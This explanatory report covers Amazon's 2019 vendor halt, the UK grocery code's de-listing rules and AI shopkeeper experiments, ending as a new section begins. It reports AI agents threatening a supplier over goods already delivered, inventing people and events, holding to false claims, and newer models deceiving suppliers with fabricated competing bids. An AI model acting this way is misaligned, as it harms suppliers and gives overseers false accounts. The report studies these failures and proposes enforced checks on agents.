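Amazon buys some of the goods it sells on its website from wholesale suppliers, which it calls vendors. Many vendors get an order every week, but on Monday 4 March 2019 thousands got none, without warning. Executives at agencies that advise vendors put the number in the tens of thousands, according to Modern Retail's *Seeking more control over brands, Amazon pulls the plug on thousands* (2019).

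The evidence in this case comes from real decisions that involved both Amazon's staff and its software, and outsiders can rarely tell which did what. Much of it comes from suppliers, consultants who sell them advice, and unnamed people who knew of Amazon's plans.

The firms that lost their orders sold $10 million or less a year through Amazon, and many dealt in bulky goods that are expensive to ship. They also had no assigned vendor manager, the Amazon employee who looks after a supplier's account, so they had no specific person to ask.

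### Three explanations in one week

In an automated first reply, Amazon blamed a technical glitch and promised orders the following week. Customer service also told some vendors that the notice was an error. But on Tuesday, Amazon told thousands of others that the change was permanent and that they would do better on its marketplace, where firms sell directly to shoppers and pay Amazon a commission. When the founder of one agency asked about the conflicting messages, senior Amazon staff said that some notices had gone out by mistake and others followed a new policy that they could not discuss.

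Amazon gave a third explanation on Saturday. In an e-mail quoted in Digiday's *Amazon walks back vendor purge as sellers look to reduce dependence*, it called the halt a "temporary pause" and said that ordering would resume. It gave the vendor 60 days to join Brand Registry, an anti-counterfeiting programme that requires a registered trademark. After that, only members would receive automatic orders. The vendor who passed on the e-mail did not own a brand, so its automatic orders were likely to stop again after the 60 days.

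Digiday reported that Amazon had reversed most of the terminations, while a Bloomberg article carried by SupplyChainBrain said that Amazon had reinstated some accounts and apologized for the inconvenience. Amazon's spokeswoman would not elaborate on the counterfeits and repeated a general statement that the company regularly reviews its relationships with sellers.

In late May Bloomberg reported that Amazon was planning a larger and permanent cut. Three people familiar with the plan said vendors selling less than $10 million a year would generally lose their wholesale orders over the next few months, with some variation by category. *Amazon expanding online marketplace as it purges wholesale suppliers, sources say*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Amazon had begun discussing which vendors to keep the previous autumn. Vendor managers could argue in writing for suppliers they wanted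 to keep, but senior leaders made the decisions. Amazon replied that it reviewed suppliers individually and that speculation about a large-scale reduction was incorrect.

### Why suppliers could not tell a policy from a fault

The March halt may have been a business policy that automated ordering carried out, not a model error. The $10 million limit appears in reports of both March and May, and Amazon was already discussing which vendors to keep months before the halt. Amazon also had a motive, because marketplace sellers bear the risk of unsold stock, pay fees and need fewer staff to manage them. If senior leaders chose which vendors to drop, the software only had to stop sending them orders.

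The evidence that a policy stopped the March orders is incomplete. The May report describes a future plan, so it does not prove who or what stopped them, and Amazon staff said that some of the March notices were mistakes. Amazon was also automating demand forecasts and price negotiations at the time, under an initiative called "hands off the wheel". A forecasting model that predicted no demand for a product would have led to a week without an order, just as a decision by senior leaders would have.

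Amazon's replies contradicted one another, so suppliers could not use them to settle the question. Modern Retail adds that Amazon's orders often pause or end for harmless reasons, so even the missing order was weak evidence.

The uncertainty harmed vendors because each explanation called for a different response. A vendor facing a glitch should wait. One facing a permanent cut should move to the marketplace at once, because the switch takes up to 120 days, according to a former vendor manager who spoke to Bloomberg. One suspected of selling counterfeits should register its trademark. A firm that waited because of Monday's message lost time it might have needed. Tuesday's message might have led a firm to start winding down a wholesale business that Amazon revived on Saturday.

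These drops are also hard to call mistakes. Amazon apparently dropped most of these vendors because they were too expensive to manage, not because it doubted they would deliver. Good performance therefore did not protect them, as was also the case at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

### What the grocery code requires

The UK already had rules on dropping grocery suppliers in 2019, but they did not bind Amazon until 1 March 2022. The rules are in the Groceries Supply Code of Practice, which followed a finding by the Competition Commission, then a UK competition authority, that some large retailers were passing excessive risks and unexpected costs to their suppliers. The code applies to designated retailers that sell more than £1 billion of groceries a year in the UK. There are now 14, including Amazon.

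A regulator called the Groceries Code Adjudicator, currently Mark White, enforces the code. The code protects only firms that supply a designated retailer directly, and only for groceries, which include food, drink, pet food, cleaning products and toiletries but not toys or electrical appliances. If a firm sells Amazon toothpaste and toys, the code covers only the toothpaste sales.

The Groceries Code Adjudicator's *Code Confident pack* (2023) reprints the full text. A retailer de-lists a supplier if it stops buying groceries from it or significantly reduces its purchases. The yardstick is how much that supplier sells to the retailer, so a cut too small for Amazon to notice can still count. The retailer has these duties:

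- It may de-list only for genuine commercial reasons. A supplier's use of its rights under the code is not such a reason.
- It must first give reasonable notice, with its reasons in writing.
- It must tell the supplier that a senior buyer will review the decision on request.
- It must let the supplier discuss the decision in an interview with the retailer's code compliance officer, an employee whom nobody in the buying team may manage.

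The code does not set a fixed number of days for reasonable notice. The notice period depends on how often the retailer orders, how long the goods keep, how much of the supplier's turnover is at stake and what harm the retailer can foresee. It must also leave enough time for the review and the interview, so the retailer has to keep buying while the supplier makes its case.

### How the duties work when software decides

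The first difficulty is noticing that a de-listing has happened. A program that orders a little less each week never makes a single decision to drop the supplier. Even a retailer whose staff make the decisions can miss such cuts, as the supermarket chain Co-op did. In the adjudicator's *Findings from the GCA investigation* (2019), Christine Tacon, White's predecessor, described how Co-op reviewed its product ranges, sold about 300 stores and let local shops swap products without recording the change centrally. Each step reduced some suppliers' orders, and Co-op often did not check whether the reduction was significant. One small supplier asked about a fall of over 50% in one product's distribution, which had apparently begun three weeks earlier without notice.

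Software could easily catch a fall of that size by comparing each supplier's orders with its own past. It would still need a person, or an answer from the supplier, to judge smaller falls. Under the adjudicator's *Guidance on De-listing practice*, whether a reduction is significant depends on whether the product is a niche one, whether the supplier makes it only for this retailer and how easily the supplier could find another customer. The guidance sets no percentage threshold. It acknowledges that retailers will often not know these things. For the same reason, the adjudicator recommended that Co-op communicate with affected suppliers to decide what was significant.

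A retailer does not necessarily avoid these duties by describing a halt as temporary. Co-op removed some products before Christmas and re-listed them in the new year, and Tacon found that this could amount to de-listing. If the code had applied to Amazon in March 2019, the "temporary pause" might also have counted as de-listing.

The requirement for genuine commercial reasons is the easiest for software to meet on paper, since a program that drops unprofitable products always has a commercial reason. But a program can also drop a supplier for a forbidden reason without anyone intending it. If it counted staff time spent on disputes as a cost of serving a supplier, a firm that often contests Amazon's deductions would look less profitable, and the program might drop it for exercising its rights.

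Software handles notice badly if its designers replace "reasonable" notice with a fixed number of weeks. Co-op's process document set minimum notice periods of 12 weeks for own-label products and two weeks for branded ones, and buyers applied them as standard without considering the supplier's circumstances. Tacon found that this broke the code. Co-op also announced an "effective date" on which products would change in its shops, but suppliers' last orders came earlier. A program could repeat this mistake if it counted the notice period to the day a product disappears from the website rather than to the supplier's last order.

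An internal Co-op audit discussed in November 2017 found that 96% of buyers gave less than the minimum notice its policy required. Co-op's IT systems were part of the cause. The law firm Mills & Reeve quotes Tacon's finding that they limited how much notice suppliers could get of changes from range reviews, which effectively prevented Co-op from following its policy. In the adjudicator's *Conclusions on Co-op conduct and enforcement measures*, she therefore recommended that the IT systems must support compliance with the code.

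Many suppliers lost little or nothing, because they found other customers or Co-op took their surplus stock. But one received notice too late in the production cycle and had to waste about 15% of its production of an item, at a cost it put at more than £200,000.

A well-designed system could avoid much of this by continuing to order until the agreed notice period ends, which a hurried buyer may forget to do. The number of changes is another reason to automate. About a quarter of Co-op's product listings ended each year, and over 10% of its suppliers lost all their business with it. Few retailers could review that many changes one by one without software to sort them.

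Software can easily produce written reasons that are hard for suppliers to check. A form letter saying that a product makes no profit would give a reason, but the supplier could not tell whether the calculation used the right purchase price or included a deduction it was disputing. The code does not specify how much detail a retailer must give. Martin Heubel, a former senior category manager at Amazon who now advises brands, told The Grocer, a trade magazine, in 2022 that the wording on notice and explanations was too imprecise to make Amazon change its practice soon.

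The right to a review is more robust, because the code defines a senior buyer as an employee who ranks above the people who buy from that supplier day to day. Even if software does all the daily buying, the supplier can insist on a review by a person. Amazon publishes contact details for a senior buyer in each main grocery category and for one who covers "Mass Vendor Relations" in all categories. It is unclear how many vendors share that last contact.

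The code sets no rules for how the senior buyer should conduct the review or when to reverse a decision. To find a mistake, the buyer needs the costs and delivery records behind the program's profit figure, and to correct it, the buyer needs the authority to overrule the program. The adjudicator's guidance comes close to requiring that authority, since it stresses the authority of buyers and compliance officers to negotiate case by case.

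### Complaints about de-listing at Amazon

Most of the complaints are about a de-listing system that Amazon's staff call CRAP, short for "cannot realise a profit", which flags products that lose money. It is unclear how much the system relies on fixed rules and how much on predictive models. It evaluates individual products rather than whole firms, but for a supplier with one main product, having it de-listed may be much the same as being dropped.

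Suppliers complained that they had as little as 24 hours' notice. After the code began to apply to Amazon, Heubel told The Grocer that the company did give notice, but often only 24 to 72 hours. That is hardly enough time for a supplier to write to a senior buyer, wait for a review and attend an interview.

Amazon has since announced several changes:

- In 2022 it promised human intervention to prevent de-listings, and said it would consider the economic impact on the supplier, as Grocery Gazette reported. According to The Grocer, its new "holistic" approach would reward exclusivity and the size of a supplier's business with Amazon while also protecting smaller firms. Amazon's announcement left open which would prevail when a small supplier had neither advantage.
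- In January 2023 it committed itself to "reasonable written notice" when the system flags a product, according to The Grocer.
- By July 2024 it had introduced minimum notice periods for de-listings and said that every supplier would have an account manager. Its statement to The Grocer did not give the length of the periods.

A minimum period is an improvement on 24 hours, but Co-op's experience suggests that it can become the standard period for everyone, which the adjudicator's guidance rules out.

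Suppliers kept complaining after the first two changes. In July 2024, The Grocer reported that they were describing Amazon as "unresponsive and unaccountable". One source told the magazine that Amazon matches the lowest price it finds, even if that price is a rival's special offer, and effectively de-lists suppliers that refuse to go along. If that is right, a rival's promotion could make Amazon lose money on a product that had been profitable. Amazon would then have a commercial reason to drop the product, even though its own pricing, not the supplier, would have caused the loss.

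In December 2023 The Grocer reported that an Amazon team had demanded lump sums of tens of thousands of pounds from suppliers under threat of de-listing. Amazon told The Grocer that the suppliers had received the notification in error, and it later withdrew the requests to all 30. As in 2019, suppliers could not tell whether the message was policy or a mistake until Amazon explained it.

Heubel has also defended Amazon's model. He told The Grocer in 2024 that suppliers expect Amazon to respond like Co-op or Waitrose, even though its business is almost entirely automated and it follows other retailers' prices. He said suppliers should adapt their forecasts and paperwork, but granted that Amazon could be more transparent. His advice is sensible for a supplier that mislabels its boxes, but doesn't help one that followed every rule and lost its orders because of a figure it has never seen.

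### Suppliers' ratings and their silence

Each year the adjudicator surveys suppliers about the 14 retailers. A retailer's score is the share of its suppliers who believe it "consistently" or "mostly" complies with the code (Reuters, in ESM Magazine, *Amazon Could Face Probe Over Treatment Of UK Grocery Suppliers, GCA Says*). Amazon came last in each of these three years.

| Year | Amazon | Highest score |
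|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47% | Co-op, 98% |
| 2025 | 66.4% | Waitrose, 97.8% |
| 2026 | 68% | Waitrose, 98% |

The 2024 figures come from The Grocer and the 2025 figures from Food Manufacture's *Amazon vs grocery watchdog*. FarmingUK's *Late payments and pricing rows rise as supplier issues persist* gives Amazon's 2026 score as 68%. The adjudicator's summary, *High Code compliance maintained as some supplier issues increase* (2026), gives the lowest score as 69% and the average as 92%.

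Most of Amazon's improvement came in one year, after White threatened it with an investigation in 2024. Amazon still scores far below the other retailers. But the score covers the whole code, including payments and forecasts, and is based on opinions, so it cannot show how many suppliers Amazon wrongly de-listed or whether software was responsible. Complaints about de-listing are also common at other retailers. Across all 14 retailers, 15% of suppliers in the 2026 survey reported de-listing without reasonable notice.

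Formal complaints are an even poorer guide. Amazon's *Summary of the GSCOP Annual Compliance Report 2025* records 37 alleged breaches and no formal disputes in that year. It also reports that all grocery suppliers had named account managers and that more than 950 employees were trained in the code. The low numbers may partly reflect these efforts, but they may also reflect suppliers' fear of complaining. The Department for Business and Trade's *Statutory Review of the Groceries Code Adjudicator* (2026) reports that suppliers who hesitated to raise problems with the adjudicator in 2025 mainly feared retaliation by the retailer. *Edition 43* (2026) of White's newsletter reports that 60% of suppliers in the 2026 survey said they would be willing to raise an issue.

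A right to review works only if suppliers dare to use it, and a supplier that sells mostly through Amazon has the most to lose by complaining. All designated retailers have promised that suppliers will suffer no consequences for raising an issue. Automated de-listing makes this promise hard to verify, because a supplier that complains in March and loses a product in June cannot tell whether the program would have dropped the product without the complaint.

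### Shortages that appear after delivery

Amazon's payment disputes show how a buyer's records can harm a supplier that did nothing wrong. Jonathan Kittow, who runs the consultancy Simply Supply Chain, told Food Manufacture that most other retailers under the code check a delivery fully when it arrives. Amazon instead relies on systems that recognise products and reconcile quantities as the goods move through its warehouses, he said, so the recorded quantity can change over days and weeks.

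Suppose a supplier delivers 1,000 cases at £20 each. After a few days Amazon's systems have registered only 800, because nobody has scanned the pallets holding the other 200. The software compares this count with the 1,000 on the invoice and deducts £4,000 for the shortage. A week later staff scan the remaining cases and the count rises to 1,000. The deduction is now unfounded, but the supplier gets its money back only if the software or an employee reopens the shortage claim.

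Kittow says that the claims are often unsubstantiated and that Amazon rejects many of the disputes suppliers raise. Suppliers who persist can often recover money, but only after a lot of work and long after the payment was due. A small firm may spend more recovering a deduction than it is worth.

The Grocer's sources said that Amazon also stopped accepting traditional proof of delivery in late 2023. Suppliers lost their main independent evidence, and Amazon settled disputes about its changing count by relying on that same count. Sources described deductions of tens of thousands of pounds on a single delivery. Ged Futter, who trains suppliers in the code, told the magazine that Amazon's various charges routinely take 15% or more of a supplier's turnover. Both figures come from critics of Amazon. Heubel attributes many shortages and unpaid invoices to suppliers not following Amazon's standardised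 procedures.

Amazon responded in January 2024 with a "Receive Variance Dashboard" that alerts suppliers when the recorded quantity differs from the quantity shipped. Suppliers then have 30 days to dispute a deduction before Amazon applies it. The delay should prevent many false claims, because most goods scanned late should turn up within that time. But when White met suppliers several months later, they reportedly told him that they had never heard of the dashboard and that the deductions continued. Amazon said it had publicised the tool in webinars and newsletters.

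Other supermarkets faced similar complaints in the 2010s and largely solved the problem through "Good Faith Receiving", in which a retailer accepts the supplier's declared quantity without counting every case. Claims have fallen by well over half since the practice spread. Late counting does less harm if the buyer pays before investigating.

It is unknown whether false shortages also influence Amazon's de-listing decisions. If Amazon used the same records in its profit calculation or a scorecard, a false shortage could cause a supplier to lose money on one delivery and then lose its orders.

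### The payment investigation

On 20 June 2025 the Groceries Code Adjudicator (2025) opened an investigation into whether Amazon had delayed payments to suppliers. It concerns only paragraph 5 of the code, which requires a retailer to pay for goods on the agreed terms and within a reasonable time. It does not cover paragraph 16, which governs de-listing. White, the Adjudicator, said he would pursue other problems at Amazon through discussion and open a further investigation if that failed.

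The investigation covers March 2022 to June 2025, focusing on the months since January 2024. White is examining how Amazon records incoming goods, handles disputed deductions and uses settlements of those deductions in its commercial negotiations. He is also looking for root causes, so his report could give the first official explanation of why the counts change.

In July 2026 White wrote in *Edition 44* (2026) of his newsletter that he had interviewed suppliers and received information from Amazon, and was analysing the evidence. He gave no completion date. After his annual conference on 29 September, the adjudicator's website still listed no result among its main news. Amazon says it is cooperating.

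If White finds a breach, he can fine Amazon up to 1% of its UK turnover. No retailer has paid such a fine. The adjudicator's *Request for information on enforcement of the Groceries Code* (2025) confirms that the Co-op investigation was the only one completed since the power to fine took effect in April 2015. In that case, Tacon made recommendations instead of imposing a fine. White is still handling de-listing through talks with the retailers. He discussed it with their compliance officers, including Amazon's, in the meetings recorded in *May/June 2026* (2026), and *GCA publishes 2025/26 annual report* lists it among his priorities for the current year.

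## AI shopkeepers that misjudged their suppliers

Amazon's systems can record a shortage because nobody has scanned the last pallets yet. AI agents made a similar mistake in 2025, when the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs had them run simulated vending machines. Some checked for deliveries a few hours too early and found none. One of them then threatened its supplier for months over goods that had already arrived.

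The evidence on AI shopkeepers comes from simulations and a few small real shops run as experiments. The 2025 models are now far out of date. Newer ones earn much more but still have trouble acting on what their records show.

### How Vending-Bench works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation by the founders of Andon Labs, gives an LLM agent $500 and charges it $2 a day to operate a vending machine. The agent searches the web for wholesalers, e-mails them and places orders by stating the products, quantities, delivery address and account to charge. A second LLM writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each firm. The goods reach the agent's storage a few days later, and an e-mail confirms the delivery. The agent then tells a sub-agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash.

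A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The LLM receives only the most recent 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history, so it has three databases for notes. The score is the agent's net worth at the end (cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price) and does not measure how the agent treats its suppliers.

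Each model did the task five times, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,217.93, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. A person who did the task once, for five hours, finished with $844.05.

### One early stock check

Most of these failures began with an order confirmation that gave an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to put them in the machine. The delivery was not due until later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. The agent only had to wait for the arrival e-mail or check again in the afternoon.

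Claude 3.5 Haiku ordered goods for $272.50 from a vendor named Adrian Everett and checked its storage once, before they arrived. It concluded that Everett had taken the money and sent nothing, although he had shipped the order. It then e-mailed him every day, at first giving him 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second's notice.

By the time of the one-second notice, Haiku was demanding $30,926.50, which covered the price of the goods, $154 for 77 days of operating fees, and $30,500 for the destruction of its business. It later raised the claim to $54,520.50. It also told the sub-agent, which could only look after the machine, to prepare a court filing and a press release. Meanwhile, the daily fee used up Haiku's cash, and Haiku never sold the goods it accused Everett of keeping.

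Everything that happened after the stock check seemed to confirm the accusation. The $2 daily fee was due regardless of what Everett did, but Haiku added it to his debt each day. It called his response "deliberately evasive". Haiku did not check the storage again, which was the only thing that could have proved it wrong.

Other models made the same timing error without blaming the supplier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the system had failed, declared the business closed and reported the next $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up, convinced that it was almost out of money when it still had about half. An early stock check can therefore lead to a false accusation against a supplier, but it often leads to other mistakes instead.

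Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure, but hundreds of messages later it recovered by comparing two dates in its own records. The delivery e-mail was dated later than its attempt to fill the machine, so it inferred that the goods must have arrived. It then had the sub-agent load them and made some sales.

More memory would probably not have prevented these failures. When Backlund and Petersson varied the memory of GPT-4o mini, the versions with more memory did worse. Haiku stopped making sales after an average of eight days, long before its memory was full.

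### Why a false belief lasts

An agent has a false belief when it keeps a false statement in its notes or messages and acts on it. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes a "self-reinforcing error", in which an agent acts on a stored conclusion and so produces observations that seem to support it. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), long tasks make this worse because the agent commits to an assumption early, reuses it at many steps and treats each intermediate result as confirmation.

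Haiku's limited memory may have added to the problem. It filled up after about 32 days on average, and from then on the oldest messages dropped out. By day 77 the stock check was probably gone, while the daily e-mails kept the accusation in memory.

An agent can keep an error in its notes even after seeing plain evidence against it. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent had noted that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. It then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. When it updated its notes, it corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot, which remained through several more updates. The error about the room later reappeared.

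*KEEPER* shows that false notes persist, and *Is this machine playing?* (2026) shows that they can also make an agent perform worse. One agent in a block-building task had written in its notes that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this and changed nothing else, the agent built significantly taller towers, so the note must have been hurting its performance.

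*Belief Memory* proposes storing several explanations with a probability for each. Haiku's notes might have listed "not sent", "still in transit" and "already in storage", and any new observation would have changed their probabilities. The method improved results in tests on long conversations and simulated household tasks. Those results may not carry over to purchasing, and the method helps only if the agent keeps making new observations.

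### Claude runs an office shop

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a shop made up of a small fridge and some baskets of goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it chose the stock, set the prices and e-mailed wholesalers. Its e-mail tool could not reach real firms, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Andon Labs employees also restocked the shop for an hourly fee. The shop could not have run without this help, so Andon Labs was a critical supplier.

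On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking plans with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius sent irritated replies and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". During the exchange it also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home in the cartoon.

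The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff reminded it that it was an LLM, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal only after inventing a meeting with that team, at which it supposedly learned that the episode was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

The threat had no consequences, and Claudius had no means of hiring another firm. But its accusation had even less basis than Haiku's, which began with a real check of the storage. In both cases the supplier responded and the agent held the response against it. The invented security meeting appeared in Claudius's notes like any other event, so an agent's notes give auditors poor evidence of what happened.

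By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that gave customers false information about their orders, sometimes because they had not used a tool to check. A GPT-5 agent falsely claimed to have software that filled Amazon shopping carts. When questioned repeatedly, it maintained the claim and gave a name for the program.

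When Andon Labs' staff were slow to handle refund requests, a supervising agent began to write about an "apocalypse" and logged that 30 minutes had passed without a response. Andon Labs found that such language tends to build up over time and that in extreme cases agents stop using their tools efficiently. An agent in that state could easily treat a supplier who takes a day to answer as having disappeared.

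The agents also identified people by display name alone. Pranksters copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to approve every purchase.

### Better records and an AI boss

Anthropic and Andon Labs then switched the shop to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave the agent software for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, showed it what each item had cost, and let it compare suppliers in a web browser. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) states that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The models and the tools changed over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

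Anthropic considers mandatory procedures among the most effective changes. In the first phase, the agent often answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date, without checking either. Later, it had to check both with its research tools before answering. With these checks, prices were higher and waits were longer, but both were more realistic.

A supervising agent helped much less, and in Anthropic's view the shop may have become profitable in spite of it. Anthropic appointed this "CEO", called Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Cash and the shopkeeping agent were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that US law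 had banned such deals since 1958.

Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so a supervisor of this kind would offer a supplier little protection. If the first agent wrongly reports a delivery missing and the supervisor reads only that report, it will probably accept it. The supervisor would have to look up the delivery itself to catch the mistake.

### Later agents and unreliable suppliers

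In the original simulation, the wholesalers were mostly honest and the agents made the mistakes. Andon Labs' next version lasts a simulated year and adds hostile suppliers and delayed deliveries, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5, starting with $500, averaged $11,181.87 over five runs in July 2026. An agent that stopped trading at the first missing delivery could hardly earn that much.

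Some of the newer agents deceive their suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less. Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 was less deceptive but also performed worse. A real supplier that cut its price to match an invented bid, or lost an order to one, would have no way of finding out, though the buyer could by comparing the agent's e-mails with the quotes it received.

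An AI agent can make high profits while judging suppliers poorly. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, with 576 suppliers, about a quarter of which turn fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning ¥100,000 into ¥1,431,425, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at avoiding fraud but made only middling profits.

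*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, November 2026) describes the simulation closest to the problem of a declining supplier. It puts 16 current models in charge of buying for a produce wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning the agent starts afresh with only its notes and the business records. In a third of the tasks, the cheapest supplier begins to deliver late and cancel more often on orders placed from day 21 onward.

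A simple program that always ordered from the cheapest supplier made $6,412 per quarter on average. Over 859 runs, only three models beat it, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749. A scripted buyer that followed experienced wholesalers' practices made $10,795.

The models often identified a problem but failed to act on it. In a closer study of nine of them, Bansal and colleagues found 136 cases in which a model wrote down a demand forecast. In 107 of these, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. The same happened with customers, who in most of the tasks ordered less after the agent had delivered too little. In 323 quarters when this occurred, the models linked the falling orders to their own short deliveries 69 times, and they also protected all their customers within three days in only 12 of those. Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the fall to outside demand on day 33 and did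 not switch on the protection until day 71.

These measurements concern stock and customers, but the same habit would matter with suppliers. Unlike Haiku, which acted drastically on a false belief, the newer agents write down something true and carry on as before, which would lead them to miss a declining supplier's failure. Bansal and colleagues saw a version of this in a smaller model they had trained to keep its commitments to customers. The model kept these commitments more consistently, but it had stocked so little early in the quarter that it came to depend on emergency purchases and the deteriorating supplier.

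Agents struggle even when every delivery comes on time. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had five models each run 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with stock that always arrived three days after the order. Four of the five did worse than a rule-based program, partly because they had difficulty using feedback to make better decisions.

### Acting without reading the records

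An agent can also skip the records altogether. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) studied this in four public-service settings: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a programme for monitoring waterways. Each setting was a folder of records, procedures and deadlines. Ten models, mostly small or older, worked in these folders under four different instructions, in 2,400 runs of up to 50 steps.

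Three of the instructions were open-ended, such as "Do what you want." The fourth told the agent to summarise the files in a short text file. The researchers later added 600 runs with a vaguer request, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing."

| Instruction | Runs that read the records | Runs that produced something |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| Have a look at the files | 90% | 19% |
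| Write a summary | 50.0% | 86.0% |

The figures for the vaguer request cover the nine models that took part in both rounds.

When the agents had a definite task, in half of the runs they never opened the records they were supposed to summarise. They produced nothing in at most 14% of runs, so in at least 36% they must have produced something without reading the records. In some runs they may have relied on an introductory file that described the folder, which would be tolerable for a brief summary but a poor basis for a decision about a supplier.

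Reading the records did not guarantee accuracy either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took up one of the pending problems in 87% of its runs under the vaguer request, more than any other model. In 35% of those runs it also wrote a file that contradicted the records.

The study may make the agents look more passive than they would be at work. Nothing in the folders changed unless the agent changed it, and the agent had nobody to ask. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, which the researchers had to count as inaction. Stronger models might also read more, although Bansal and colleagues found a similar gap between knowing and doing in the best models of late 2026.

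The wording of a purchasing department's instructions matters. An agent told to "review our suppliers" might read a lot and decide nothing. If the instruction is to "draft a termination letter to the supplier that missed Tuesday's delivery", an agent that behaves like those in the study may write the letter without checking whether the delivery was missed.

### Check the record, then ask the supplier

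These failures suggest that before an agent cancels an order, suspends a supplier or threatens legal action, it should look up the order and the delivery again and ask the supplier what happened.

Haiku checked its storage before the delivery was due. A useful check has to come after the delivery period ends, and it should cover the stock as well as the order. When the agent contacts the supplier, it should name the order and ask when the goods left the warehouse and who carried them. The supplier then needs a fixed number of working days, rather than minutes, to answer. If the buyer cannot wait, the agent can order a small quantity elsewhere, which is easy to undo if the delivery turns up.

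The buyer's software should enforce these steps, because an agent may skip a check or falsely claim to have made it. The software could block the agent from suspending a supplier until the log shows a new stock query and a message to the supplier. It should attach the raw results to the suspension request, so that the person approving it does not have to rely on the agent's summary. In Claudius's case, a search of the message log for "Sarah" would have found nothing.

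The best support for this safeguard comes from Project Vend, where mandatory checks made prices and delivery times more realistic, and from the Gemini run that recovered by comparing two dates. None of the experiments tested it on decisions to drop suppliers.

The safeguard also has limits. Amazon's changing counts show that the buyer's record can be wrong, and checking a wrong record twice doesn't correct it. Suppliers can also lie, as many do in *E-Commerce Bench*. When the record and the supplier disagree, third-party evidence, such as the carrier's proof of delivery, can settle the matter. If there is none, the agent should refer the case to a person, under a rule based on the agent's confidence and the stakes.

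### What a small shop cannot show

A vending machine business has hardly any critical suppliers. If one wholesaler stops selling crisps, another can deliver them within days, whereas a factory may need months to test and approve a new source of hydraulic seals. The simulated shops therefore show how an agent misjudges a supplier, but not how much the mistake would harm a manufacturer.

These cases cannot show how often AI shopkeepers would misjudge suppliers in practice. In the simulations, five runs per model are too few to estimate the rate of a rare error, and the suppliers follow scripts or use an LLM to reply. In Project Vend, the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed tricking the agent, which ordinary colleagues would have less reason to do.

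A large buyer has protections that the simulated shops lack. Its warehouse staff would see the pallets that the agent had reported missing, and a supplier with a contract could phone someone. But these protections depend on people having time to notice errors, and a large buyer may automate purchasing so that fewer people need to check. Haiku had only one supplier to accuse, but an agent that made the same timing error at a company with thousands of suppliers could repeat it every morning with each supplier whose delivery was due that afternoon.

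## Experiments on how AI agents choose between sellers

The vending machine agents misjudged suppliers they had already ordered from. An AI agent can also harm a supplier before ordering from it, by choosing a rival for a reason unrelated to either offer. The evidence on such choices comes from experiments, most of them in simulated shops, and no real order depended on the results.

### How to test a choice

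If two sellers offer the same part at the same price, with equal delivery dates and records, an agent has no reason to prefer either, so each should win about half the time over many trials. A researcher then changes one feature, such as which offer comes first, and randomly chooses which seller it favours. If the favoured seller wins far more than half the trials, the feature must be the cause.

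Shuffling the offers can hide a bias if the researcher looks only at the totals. An agent that always picks the first offer will choose each of two sellers half the time when the order is random, so it will appear indifferent. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) warn against this mistake in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. In their experiment, a sales phrase appears equally often on each of two products, and equally often in first and second place, so they can count the wins for each combination.

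Longer lists need more runs. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) rotate the list so that each result occupies every position once, which takes ten runs for ten search results.

### Magentic Marketplace and the first offer

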